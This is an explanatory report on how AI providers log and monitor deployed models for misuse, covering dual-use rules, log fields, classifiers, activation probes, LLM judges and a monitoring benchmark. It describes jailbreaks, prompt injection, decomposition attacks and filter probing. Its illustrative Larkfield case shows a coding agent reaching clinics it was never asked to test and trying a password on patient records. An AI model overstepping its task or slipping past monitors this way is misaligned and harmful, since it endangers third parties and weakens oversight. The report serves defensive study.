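# Monitoring deployed AI systems for misuse and near misses, and the dual-use rules that call for it

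## Dual-use AI, misuse and the reasons for keeping logs

Companies that offer AI models to the public keep logs, which are time-stamped records of what a system received, produced and did. Staff and software search the logs for misuse, meaning deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm or break the provider's rules. They also look for unintended problems. An incident is an event in which the use or behaviour of an AI system led to harm, and a near miss is an event that could have led to harm but did not.

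The American research institute RAND gives the usual reasons for monitoring in its AI security guide, *Recording Agent and Model Activity, Tool Invocation, and Prompt Chains*. Monitoring lets an organisation detect "misuse patterns or near misses" and helps it comply with rules on dual-use technology. RAND gives no measurements for either claim. Both rest on a feature of the models that makes harmful use hard to recognise when it happens.

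### The same request from two people

Something is dual-use if people can use it for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes. One of many examples in biology is snake venom research, which led to the blood-pressure drug captopril. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, cites this case in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). Vaccine research is also dual-use, because a scientist who wants to stop a virus needs much of the same knowledge as one who wants to spread it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, called telling them apart "an incredibly nuanced situation" in remarks to The New York Times, quoted in Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research*.

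The overlap is even closer in cybersecurity. A vulnerability is a software flaw that lets an outsider do something the owner never meant to allow. Defenders look for vulnerabilities to fix them and attackers look for them to break in, but the work can be identical until someone acts on the finding. In June 2026, researchers at Amazon found a way to prompt Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released, to identify several vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit the flaw. The US government responded with export controls. Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter, looked at the same evidence and argued in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the outputs were routine defensive work and that weaker models, including competitors', could produce them too.

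Developers try to stop harmful requests immediately by training models to refuse them and by adding classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests or answers that look dangerous. Anthropic describes three zones of requests: plainly harmful, ambiguous (such as a search for vulnerabilities), and probably innocent. Its cyber classifiers for Fable 5 blocked the harmful and ambiguous zones and, as a deliberate "safety margin", part of the probably innocent one. After the Amazon report, the company trained a new classifier that stopped the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flagged more ordinary coding and debugging. For biology, by contrast, a later update in August 2026 made the system hand questions to a less capable model about 85% less often in Anthropic's tests.

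A better classifier can reduce both kinds of error, but it cannot distinguish between two people who send the same words. Suppose one in 10,000 people who ask about a certain class of software flaw means harm, and attackers are three times as likely as defenders to phrase the question in a particular way. Under Bayes' rule, we multiply the starting odds by that ratio, so the odds that someone who uses that phrasing means harm are about three in 10,000. Refusing these requests would turn away about 3,300 legitimate users for every attacker stopped, while answering them would let the attacker through.

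If the same account's log contains four more facts, each ten times as common among attackers and each independent of the rest, the odds rise 10,000-fold, to about three to one in favour of harm. Real clues usually overlap, so the true increase would be smaller. The basic argument for keeping records is that evidence about intent builds up across an account's activity, and a filter that checks only one message misses most of it.

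Capable attackers also try to make each message reveal little about their intent. Anthropic wrote in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), its account of operations it had disrupted, that they use the dual-use nature of biology to maintain "plausible deniability", a passage quoted in Fox Business' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to use AI for biological weapons*. Some harmful requests will also get past any filter. Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, the techniques that bypass its safeguards, and lists later analysis of misuse patterns among its additional defences.

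### Three kinds of dual-use rule

"Dual-use" has a different legal meaning depending on whether the speaker works in trade, in the life sciences or in AI policy.

In trade law, "dual-use" covers civilian goods and technology with military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples and points to the Wassenaar Arrangement, under which exporting states coordinate their controls. These rules govern transfer, so an exporter may need a licence before an item crosses a border or before a foreign national gains access to controlled technology in the exporter's own country.

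The United States extended this system on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department told Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Fable and Mythos models. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal novelties. First, Commerce had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its source code or its weights (the numbers that determine its output), as controlled technology. Second, Commerce was now treating remote use as an export, though it had long held that using software remotely, with no transfer of code or technology, was not one. Three advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 rest on that earlier view, and a bill then before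 Congress would have granted the power Commerce now assumed it had. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued.

On June 30, the department lifted its controls on who could receive the technology. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the department did so after Anthropic agreed to detect and address security risks proactively, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government. These commitments involve monitoring how people use the models. Commerce kept the option of reimposing the restrictions if the company fell short.

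In the life sciences, dual-use oversight applies to research projects. A funder or an institution's review committee examines a proposed experiment and asks whether its results, methods or materials could help somebody cause serious harm. The best-known case is gain-of-function work, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The reviewers know the scientist's name, the laboratory and the stated purpose of the work, and they have weeks to decide. An AI developer that receives a question about the same experiment often has none of this information and must respond within minutes or seconds. Other checks come later, because a person with harmful knowledge still has to obtain materials. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline for AI developers from NIST, the US standards institute, mentions one such check, the screening of orders for synthetic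 DNA and RNA.

In AI policy, "dual-use" describes the model, regardless of what any given user is doing with it. Regulators ask what the system can do because the same general-purpose system may help with vaccines, malware and tax returns.

### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, published under the title *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), defined the dual-use kind. To qualify, a model had to meet these conditions:

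- It learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision, in which the training signal comes from the data and not from human labels.
- It had at least tens of billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers that training sets.
- It was applicable across a wide range of contexts.
- It showed high performance at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, national economic security, or national public health or safety, or somebody could easily modify it to do so.

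The order gave three examples of such tasks: making it substantially easier for non-experts to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; enabling powerful cyberattacks by automatically finding and exploiting vulnerabilities; and escaping human control by deception.

NIST copied this definition almost word for word into the glossary of its draft AI 800-1. A model meets the definition even if its developer gives it to users with technical safeguards that try to block the dangerous capabilities.

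The size condition is cruder. NIST acknowledged that many smaller, specialised models can also do harm, but left them outside the draft's scope. A compact model built only for biological sequences could be too small and too narrow to qualify, however dangerous its output. The term "foundation model" is also loose. A report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency within the Commerce Department, noted that AI researchers often use it with no parameter threshold, and that not every foundation model has dual-use capabilities.

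President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025). NIST had already issued the second public draft of AI 800-1 that month, citing the revoked order among the draft's foundations, along with a statute and a national security memorandum. The guidelines were always voluntary, so the revocation did not change any company's obligations under them. The definition remains a reference point, and RAND still refers readers to NIST's guidance for recommended practice.

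In June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which introduced a narrower category, "covered frontier models". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified benchmark of their cyber capabilities. The test considers neither biology nor parameter count. Developers may volunteer a covered model for government examination for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The order expressly bars reading its provisions as authority for mandatory licensing.

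The Congressional Research Service compared this early oversight to the Wassenaar controls and warned of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part. Outsiders cannot yet check how wide the category is. Officials finalised the framework in August without publishing it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026). In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as an unknown.

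### Who can see what

Four parties stand between a trained model and its effects, and each can observe different things. The developer is the organisation that trains the model. If it also runs the model for customers, it can record the prompts, outputs and tool calls that pass through its servers, along with the account used. A tool call is a model's instruction to other software, such as a web browser or a code runner. The developer cannot see what a customer does with an answer afterwards.

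A deployer is an organisation that uses an AI system in its own work or service, such as a bank with a chatbot or a firm that sells a coding assistant built on someone else's model. It knows its users, sometimes by name, and what the product is for. The model's developer may see a single business account that combines the traffic of thousands of people.

What a cloud platform can see of its customers' AI use depends on what it sells. A company that only rents out computers sees the customer, the bill and the load on its machines. One that runs models as a managed service also handles the prompts, though its contracts may forbid it to store or read them. Anthropic offers Fable 5 directly and through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, so several companies can hold records of the same model's use. NIST asks providers of computing power chiefly to protect model weights from theft. It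 asks hosting platforms, which distribute models for download, to have terms of service and systems that monitor and report misuse. These platforms can see who published a model and how often people download it, but any logs of its use after download are on the user's own machine.

The user sees only one account's activity but knows the purpose behind it, which everyone else has to infer.

### From record to improvement

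According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, the company's team detects concerning activity, investigates it, attributes it to someone where the evidence allows, bans the accounts, strengthens the safeguards and shares what it has learned. The team needs logs of how the systems were used to do this work.

Larkfield is a small company that sells a coding agent built on another firm's model. A customer starts an agent run, a single task that the agent carries out through messages, tool calls and tool results. The customer says that a clinic has hired them to test the security of its appointment system. Larkfield logs the request, every action the agent takes, every result, the account and the time.

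A monitor, a system that reads activity and scores how likely it is to be harmful, gives the opening request a low score because security testers send such requests every day. An hour later the score jumps because the agent's tool calls have reached the computers of two other clinics that the customer never mentioned.

An analyst reads the whole run in the morning. The agent had found a working password for patient records at one of those clinics, and only the requirement for a second login code kept it out. Larkfield therefore has a near miss as well as a case of suspected misuse. The analyst asks the customer for written permission from all three clinics and gets no reply.

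Larkfield suspends the account, warns the clinics, and checks whether any law requires it to notify an authority. It also alerts the model's developer, which can search for similar activity through other deployers, whose traffic Larkfield cannot see. Larkfield's engineers then write a rule to detect runs that go beyond the systems a customer has named. Before turning it on, they test it on last month's logs to count how many honest customers it would have interrupted.

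If the customer had produced a contract covering all three clinics, the analyst would have closed the alert and told the engineers that the score had raised a false alarm. The log would have been identical until the contract arrived.

Providers run this cycle at scale. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, analysed 832 accounts that the company had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had together identified the accounts, and the company used the results of the analysis to update its classifiers. The figure includes only the accounts Anthropic caught. The number it missed is harder to obtain because harmful log entries are not marked in advance.

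## What the logs of models and agents contain

The details a company records determine what a monitor or an investigator can find. The simplest case is a chat turn, which is one message from a user and the model's reply. The log of an agent run contains the same details for every step, along with each action the agent took.

### The fields of a chat turn

An account identifier links a turn to a customer, which lets analysts combine clues from different days. A session identifier links the turn to the rest of the conversation, so analysts can follow a request that a user spread over several messages. Timestamps show when and how often an account sends requests. An account that sends one every two seconds all night is probably running a script, which is normal for a business but unusual for someone with a personal chat subscription.

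Engineers can use the logged model version to trace a rise in harmful answers to a particular update. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI*, an open-source project's list of standard log fields, has separate fields for the model the customer requested and the model that answered. The two can differ, as when Fable 5 hands a question to a weaker model. An investigator who saw only the requested model would then attribute the answer to the wrong one.

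The system prompt contains the instructions that a deployer gives the model before the user's first message. It provides context that the user's words lack. For example, a request to explain a piece of malware is ordinary in a security firm's help desk but strange in a recipe app. The system prompt can itself be evidence of misuse if the deployer wrote harmful instructions in it.

Most monitors for dangerous content check the input and the output. The input shows what the user wanted, but only the output shows whether the model refused, gave a vague reply or provided something dangerous. A company that stores only prompts can therefore count attempts but not successes. Attempts are also easy to overcount, because chat software usually sends the model the whole conversation again at every turn, and OpenTelemetry's input field holds that full history. A search for a suspicious sentence will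 find it again in every later turn, so a careless count can record one request as twenty.

The safeguard decision records whether a classifier flagged or blocked the turn, preferably with its score. A series of blocked requests followed by one that got through may mean somebody was testing the filter. Engineers also need these decisions to find false alarms. OpenTelemetry has fields for an evaluator's score, label and explanation, which could hold a monitor's verdict, but each evaluator sets its own scale. A score of 1 can mean "relevant" in one system and "not relevant" in another, so anyone who merges two companies' logs has to check the documentation first.

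Tokens are the pieces of text that models read and write, and counting them measures the volume of use without revealing the content. A sudden jump in the count may come from a stolen password or from somebody copying the model's answers in bulk. A company can keep the counts after it deletes the text.

Network and payment signals, such as the internet address, device and payment card, help analysts connect accounts that one person controls. An internet address alone is weak evidence, because thousands of people on a university or mobile network can share one. OpenTelemetry's generative AI list has no field for the account holder, the payment or the permissions a user granted. A company that wants this information alongside the prompt has to match records from its sign-in, billing and approval systems, which works only if those systems share an identifier.

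### Agent runs, traces and spans

An agent's log also needs the name of each tool it used, the arguments it passed to the tool, and the result. The name shows the kind of action and can reveal an agent that uses tools its job does not require. The arguments show which page, file or computer the agent acted on. The result shows whether the action worked. It may also contain the cause of the agent's later behaviour, because a web page can carry hidden instructions that an agent reads and follows. If the log also records what the user allowed, an analyst can compare that with what the agent did.

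Engineers usually store these steps as spans. A span records one piece of work. In OpenTelemetry, each span has a name, a start and end time, a set of attributes, and the identifier of its parent, the span that started it. The first span has no parent. All the spans of one task form a trace, which software can draw as a tree by following the parent identifiers. When a task runs across several computers, each program must pass the trace's identifier to the next, or the tree breaks at that point.

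OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* defines one span for creating an agent and another for invoking it. The invocation span can record the agent's name, version and identifier, the conversation it belongs to, and token counts. Each tool call gets its own span.

The default settings work well for engineers looking for faults but poorly for investigators. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording a tool's name but makes its arguments and results "Opt-In". The project also advises that logging software should not capture system prompts, inputs or outputs by default, because they are sensitive, often large, and expensive to store. These are good reasons, but a company that installs such software and keeps the defaults will have the outline of every agent run and almost none of the content. RAND recommends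 commercial monitoring products such as Langfuse, Datadog and Dynatrace for spotting dual-use patterns, but does not specify which fields a buyer should switch on.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reported that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026 and that they were still in development in late August, with no official release. Wang was writing for TrueFoundry, which sells a gateway, a program that sits between a company's software and the models it uses. But Wang acknowledges that a gateway records only the traffic that passes through it and misses any tool that an agent runs locally.

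### Ten events from one run

In the run that Larkfield's analyst read in the morning, the main agent might have started a second agent, its child, to do part of the work.

| Event | Time | Source | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20:10:04 | Customer | Asks for a security test of one clinic's appointment system |
| 2 | 20:10:31 | Customer | Grants the agent network access, with no list of allowed systems |
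| 3 | 20:14:50 | Main agent | Opens the clinic's login page; the result includes links to two partner clinics |
| 4 | 20:52:17 | Main agent | Starts a child agent and tells it to check the partners for the same weaknesses |
| 5 | 21:03:40 | Child agent | Connects to the second clinic, which responds |
| 6 | 21:05:12 | Child agent | Connects to the third clinic, which responds |
| 7 | 21:05:13 | Monitor | Raises its score and puts the run in the queue for review |
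| 8 | 21:09:26 | Child agent | Tries a password on the third clinic's patient records; the site accepts it and asks for a second code |
| 9 | 21:11:02 | Child agent | Sends its findings to the main agent |
| 10 | 21:12:45 | Main agent | Gives the customer a report |

If Larkfield had left out tool arguments and results, events 5, 6 and 8 would each contain only the name of a tool and two times. The analyst could see that an agent connected to something twice and tried to log in somewhere, but could not identify the clinics or warn them. The monitor would have had no basis for raising its score, since the addresses were what made the run look suspicious. The log would also no longer show the near miss, because the login tool worked properly and produced no error, and only the text of the answer it returned shows that the password was right.

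If Larkfield had kept the arguments but not the link between the two agents, the trace would break after event 4. The analyst would find a test confined to one clinic and, separately, an agent that contacted two more clinics with no customer request recorded above it. The account identifier might reconnect them. But if the customer had twenty runs open that evening, or the child agent's spans carried only Larkfield's own service account, the analyst would have to guess from the timestamps which run the agent belonged to.

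The link also matters for deciding who was at fault. The customer named one clinic, and the main agent found the other two on a web page and passed them to its child. This suggests that the agent overstepped its task, but the log would look the same if the customer had expected it to do this.

The model's written reasoning could help explain event 4 if Larkfield stored it, but written reasoning is becoming a less dependable record. In *Loss of Oversight*, published by the UK AI Security Institute, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues warned that AI systems may become harder to investigate. The institute also reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

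### Formal standards for AI logging

Two formal standards on AI logging were well advanced in 2026. One, ISO/IEC 24970, comes from the two main international standards bodies and covers event logging in AI systems in general. According to StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging (ISO/IEC FDIS 24970)*, it sets out common capabilities, requirements and an information model, and companies should use it with a risk management system. It reached its final draft in spring 2026, and StandICT.eu still listed it at that stage in September.

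The European draft, prEN 18229-1, builds on the international one. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, sent it out for comment in May 2026 as the first part of their *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that the international text supplies the technical foundation and the European text maps it onto the EU AI Act. Once the EU recognises the European standard, a company that follows it can presume that it meets the corresponding legal requirements. Smith stressed in June that neither document was final.

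VDE, the German electrical engineering association, lists the European draft's subjects, which include how to implement logging, how to use risk management to choose which events to log, what a deployer needs for its own monitoring, and special provisions for identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. The draft separates changes inside the system, such as in its performance or data, from changes outside it, such as in its users. Detecting malicious users is not on VDE's list, though a company could add it through its own risk assessment.

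The European standard may also be published with known flaws. CEN and CENELEC (2025) adopted a temporary shortcut for AI standards because the standards were urgently needed for the AI Act. If the response to a draft is positive, the organisations can publish it without a formal vote and leave the comments for the next version.

### Making logs hard to alter

A log is poor evidence if somebody could have changed it without leaving a trace. Passwords and access rules help, but an administrator, or an intruder who has stolen an administrator's password, can often get around them.

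One protection is a chain of hashes. A hash function turns any text into a short number of fixed length, and even a tiny change to the text produces a completely different number. The logging software calculates the hash of each entry from the entry itself and the hash before it:

hash(n) = H( hash(n − 1), entry n )

If someone changes the clinic's address in event 5, the stored hash for event 5 no longer matches. Correcting that hash breaks the match for event 6, and so on to the end of the log. An intruder could recalculate all of these hashes, because the hash function is public. Larkfield can defend against this by sending the latest hash every few minutes to an outside party, such as an auditor. The outside copy also shows if someone has cut off the end of the log. The chain alone can't show this, because a shortened chain is still consistent with itself.

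Write-once storage prevents anyone, including administrators, from overwriting or deleting an entry before a set date. This can conflict with a promise to delete customers' text. To avoid the conflict, the company can put only the hash of each prompt in the permanent chain and keep the prompt elsewhere, so that it can delete the prompt without breaking the chain. The company should mix a random number into each hash and delete that number along with the prompt. Otherwise someone could guess a short prompt, hash the guess and check whether it matches.

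Synchronised clocks keep logged events in the correct order. A computer clock that runs slow by 20 parts in a million loses about 1.7 seconds a day. After two days, such a clock on the server that runs the tools could make an agent appear to act three seconds before the customer gave permission. Servers avoid this by regularly correcting their clocks against a common source.

None of these measures helps when the software wrote a false entry or did not record an action at all.

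### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep by default

Companies delete most of their logs fairly soon. OpenAI creates abuse monitoring logs for its API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. These logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or if OpenAI reasonably needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The default depends on the feature. OpenAI keeps no abuse log for audio transcription, but it keeps conversations that a customer stores through the API until the customer deletes them.

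Anthropic also deletes ordinary API inputs and outputs within 30 days. In its consumer apps, it keeps chats until the user deletes them, then removes them from its back-end systems within 30 days, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*. If an automated system flags a chat as violating the usage policy, Anthropic keeps the text for up to two years and the classifier's scores for up to seven. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same periods for business customers. Once the text is deleted, an investigator can see that a classifier flagged an account but cannot reread the chat to check whether the flag was right.

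Anthropic's *Covered Models* requires prompts and outputs from the company's most capable models, the Fable and Mythos models, to be kept for at least 30 days, including when the models run on other companies' clouds. The rule exists because some misuse shows only across many requests, a point OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also makes. Both companies still let some customers have zero data retention, a contract term under which they store no prompts or outputs after returning the answer.

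A 30-day retention limit matters most when a victim reports an attack late. Suppose an account starts preparing an attack on March 1 and the victim reports it on April 20. If the company deletes unflagged text after 30 days, investigators can no longer examine any activity from before March 21 that the classifier did not flag at the time.

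## Detecting misuse within a single conversation or agent run

Providers delete most unflagged text within about a month, so the detectors that score activity as it happens largely determine what an investigator can read later. Providers use trained text classifiers, probes of a model's internal state, and language models that act as judges. Each scores a conversation or agent run and compares the score with a threshold. They differ in the data they use, how much they cost and how easily a company can change what they detect.

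### Text classifiers

Anthropic's current text classifiers developed from those in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which are named after a written "constitution" that sets out what to allow and what to block. A language model uses these rules to write many example conversations of both kinds. Developers then train a smaller language model to give the harmful examples high scores. They run it on ordinary conversations and pick a score threshold that very few of them exceed.

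The original system had one classifier for prompts and another for answers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with a single "exchange classifier" because some answers look harmless without the question. The new classifier checks the prompt, then evaluates the answer together with the prompt as the model writes it, and can stop the answer partway through.

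Anthropic asked testers to get past each system and obtain answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It counted a breach as serious if it produced more than five answers at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. Testers found 13 serious breaches in 695,000 queries against the older system and two in 226,000 against the exchange classifier. The exchange classifier's rate was about half the older system's, although two breaches are too few to measure the improvement precisely. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run.

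### Probes that read a model's activations

When a language model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as its input. The simplest kind is linear:

score = σ( w · h + b )

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. To train the probe, developers run the model on labelled conversations, save the activations, and find the values of w and b that best separate the harmful conversations from the harmless ones. The trained probe can score every token the model reads or writes.

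Probes take little compute because they reuse what the model has already computed. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) contrasts this with running the whole output through another language model. Cunningham and colleagues estimated that a probe on every layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B would need about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many. Earlier work at Anthropic by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, found that linear probes performed about as well as a standalone classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model.

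Training a probe to score a conversation in progress is hard because the label usually applies to the whole conversation. A conversation that becomes harmful may begin with several harmless paragraphs, and a simple training method would penalise the probe for giving them low scores. *Constitutional Classifiers++* changed the training so that the tokens with the highest harm scores counted most. It also averaged scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not trigger an alarm. On about 7,000 recorded attempts to obtain dangerous information, the resulting probe nearly matched a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

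Only a company that runs the model can use a probe. Larkfield buys access to another firm's model, so it sees the text but not the activations. Developers also have to train a new probe for each model, because the same activations can mean different things in different models.

The operator must then decide whether an answer should wait for the probe. *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026) describes open-source software that supports both options. An inline probe can stop a request before the next token but can slow the answer. An asynchronous probe runs alongside the model and adds no delay, but the user may already have the text when an alert arrives. For inline probes, the operator also chooses what happens if the probe takes too long. Letting the request through leaves a gap in monitoring, while blocking it means that a fault in the probe disrupts the service.

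### Language models as judges

A judge is a general-purpose language model that reads a transcript and follows written instructions, such as "rate how suspicious the latest action is from 1 to 10." A company can change what a judge looks for by editing the instructions, while a classifier or an ordinary probe needs new training data. A judge can also write out its reasons, which gives an analyst a starting point. But using a judge to check every step of a long agent run is expensive because it has to process a great deal of text.

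Misuse is also harder to recognise in agents than in chatbots. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents control of an isolated computer and asked them to carry out harmful tasks, such as disabling its firewall. Language models that judged the agents' actions and written reasoning were right only 77% of the time on average, and they were much worse at recognising unsafe computer use than unsafe chatbot answers. Summarising the activity in stages improved performance by up to 13%. The judges were GPT-4o and three versions of Claude Sonnet, all now old, so newer models may do better. An accuracy figure also combines missed attacks with false alarms, which have very different consequences for a provider.

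### Why the cheap detector goes first

Providers often arrange detectors in tiers. A cheap one reads everything and passes anything suspicious to a more expensive one. If c₁ is the cost of the cheap detector per conversation, c₂ the cost of the expensive one, and e the share of conversations that the cheap detector passes on, the average cost is:

C = c₁ + e × c₂

Cunningham and colleagues initially tried this with two text classifiers. The first used about a third as much compute as the second and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If running the second classifier on all traffic takes 1 unit of compute, the combined system takes 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units. The first classifier accounts for more than three quarters of that because it runs on all traffic.

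They then replaced the lightweight classifier with a probe, which uses almost no compute and passed on about 5.5% of traffic. The formula gives roughly 0.055 units of compute, about an eighth of the previous figure, which matches the reduction they reported. The whole system used about one fortieth as much compute as the original exchange classifier, partly because they had also moved to more efficient models.

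The first detector, which uses less compute than the second, can raise many false alarms because each one only leads to another check. Its misses are more serious because the second detector never checks them. Developers therefore set the first detector's threshold low. In Anthropic's system, when the probe flags a conversation, the final score is a weighted average of the probe's score (55%) and the text classifier's score (45%). The two work well together because they tend to make different mistakes. On jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores agreed less closely with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other.

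### Detectors in production

Anthropic tested this system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, meaning the detectors scored traffic without affecting the answers. They would have refused 0.05% of queries, or about one in every 110 that the probe passed on. The 2025 system had refused 0.38% and added 23% to computing costs. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking the new system and found one serious breach. Nobody found a single technique that drew detailed answers to all eight questions.

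*AI Safety at the Frontier*, a research digest, reported in its January 2026 edition that both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had deployed tiered systems that start with a probe. For biology, OpenAI has instead used a fast classifier as the first tier, which checks only whether the content concerns biology. This filter is simple, but it sends harmless biology content, such as students' homework, to the next tier.

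OpenAI added activation classifiers, its name for probes, to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra in 2026. OpenAI says they can stop unsafe answers during generation, and it also scans certain conversations in real time. It says the cyber safeguards on Sol block about ten times as much "potentially harmful activity" as those on earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that this could inconvenience harmless users, and it let them retry on a weaker model. The tenfold figure does not measure how much of the blocked activity was misuse.

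Before releasing GPT-6 Astra in September, OpenAI similarly warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the safeguards might slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including long agent runs and tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Astra refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers higher risk.

Monitoring at this scale can be expensive. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new activation classifiers score every token, add roughly 20% to computing costs, and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes. These classifiers look for unauthorised actions by OpenAI's own models, so detecting misuse by customers may cost more or less. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) confirms that the company monitors all of its customers' tool-using Astra activity for unauthorised actions by the model, at "significant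 compute cost".

### When a flag comes at the right time

For an agent, the timing of a flag matters as much as the flag itself, because a correct alert cannot recover stolen data that the agent has already sent to someone. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) presents a test, built at Oxford, that measures this timing. It describes a monitor by its view (which parts of the run it sees), its cadence (which messages it scores), and its scoring function (how it turns what it sees into a number).

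The monitor raises its first flag at the first message whose score reaches the threshold θ:

t*(θ) = the smallest t, among the messages it scores, for which score(t) ≥ θ

If no score reaches θ, the monitor never flags the run. Lowering θ catches more harmful runs and interrupts more harmless ones.

The benchmark gives credit for a first flag only if it falls within the "harm window". The window opens when the agent first commits to a harmful act and closes with the tool call that achieves the harmful goal. In one example, an agent commits at message 25 to sending an email that tricks people into revealing their passwords. It collects the passwords, logs in, and sends out stolen data at message 68. A first flag from message 25 to 68 counts as on time. A flag at message 1 would interrupt the agent before it had done anything wrong, and one at message 71 would come after the data had been sent.

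If the two extra clinics in Larkfield's run had not agreed to a security test, the window would have opened when the main agent told its child to check them and closed when the child tried the password. Larkfield's monitor raised its score about four minutes before the password attempt, so its flag would have counted as on time. But the flag did not stop the attempt, because Larkfield had set the monitor to put suspicious runs in a queue for the morning.

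### The Oxford benchmark

Pramod and colleagues assembled about 6,200 transcripts covering two kinds of threat. In a decomposition attack, the user splits a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. In a prompt injection, the harmful instruction comes from a source other than the user, such as an email the agent reads. The collection also includes harmless runs, runs that mix harmful steps with unrelated ones, and 1,644 copies of harmful runs in which the agent refuses partway through.

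They tested 17 monitor configurations, most of them language models with different instructions and views of the run. The results below come from monitors built on Google's Gemma 4 26B. AUC is the probability that a monitor scores a randomly chosen harmful run higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so 0.5 is chance. Recall and on-time flags are each monitor's best results when flagging at most 10% of harmless runs.

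| Monitor | Split task: AUC | Split task: recall | Split task: on time | Injection: AUC | Injection: recall | Injection: on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sees only the agent's current message | 0.904 | 78.4% | 33.4% | 0.921 | 81.5% | 62.4% |
| Sees the whole run so far, judges the overall intent | 0.960 | 95.6% | 16.6% | 0.521 | none within limit | none within limit |
| Sees the whole run so far, judges the agent's latest action | 0.952 | 94.3% | 43.3% | 0.985 | 99.7% | 94.9% |
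| Picks out suspicious quotations, then judges them | 0.953 | 93.2% | 49.5% | 0.990 | 99.5% | 90.0% |

A monitor's instructions strongly affected how well it worked. The monitor told to judge overall intent was the best at recognising split tasks but almost useless against prompt injection, where its strictest usable threshold still flagged 63% of harmless runs. A monitor that saw the same information but was told to judge the agent's latest action avoided this problem and did almost as well on split tasks. A company that tested monitors against only one of these threats could easily choose the wrong monitor.

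Timing was much worse for split tasks. The best monitor recognised 93% of them but placed its first flag in the window only half the time. That timing figure is optimistic because the researchers chose the threshold on the same runs they used to measure the result. Choosing it on separate runs lowered the on-time share by about 12 percentage points on average for the Gemma monitors.

Nearly all of the mistimed flags came too early, often on preparatory steps that did no direct harm. When the researchers also counted flags up to four messages before the window as on time, the on-time share rose by 14 to 27 percentage points for the five monitors they compared. An early flag can still prevent an attack, so the original on-time figures understate how useful the monitors are for prevention. But an early flag gives an analyst weaker evidence, and a provider that acts on such flags automatically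 will interrupt more people whose next request would have been innocent.

On most of the models tested, monitors that judged actions also flagged between 28% and 48% of the runs in which the agent refused at the point where harm would have begun. These flags are false alarms if the aim is to stop harmful actions, but they may be useful for finding users with harmful intentions, since a refused request is still evidence about the person who made it. Providers therefore need to decide whether they are monitoring the agent or the user before they can count the monitor's errors.

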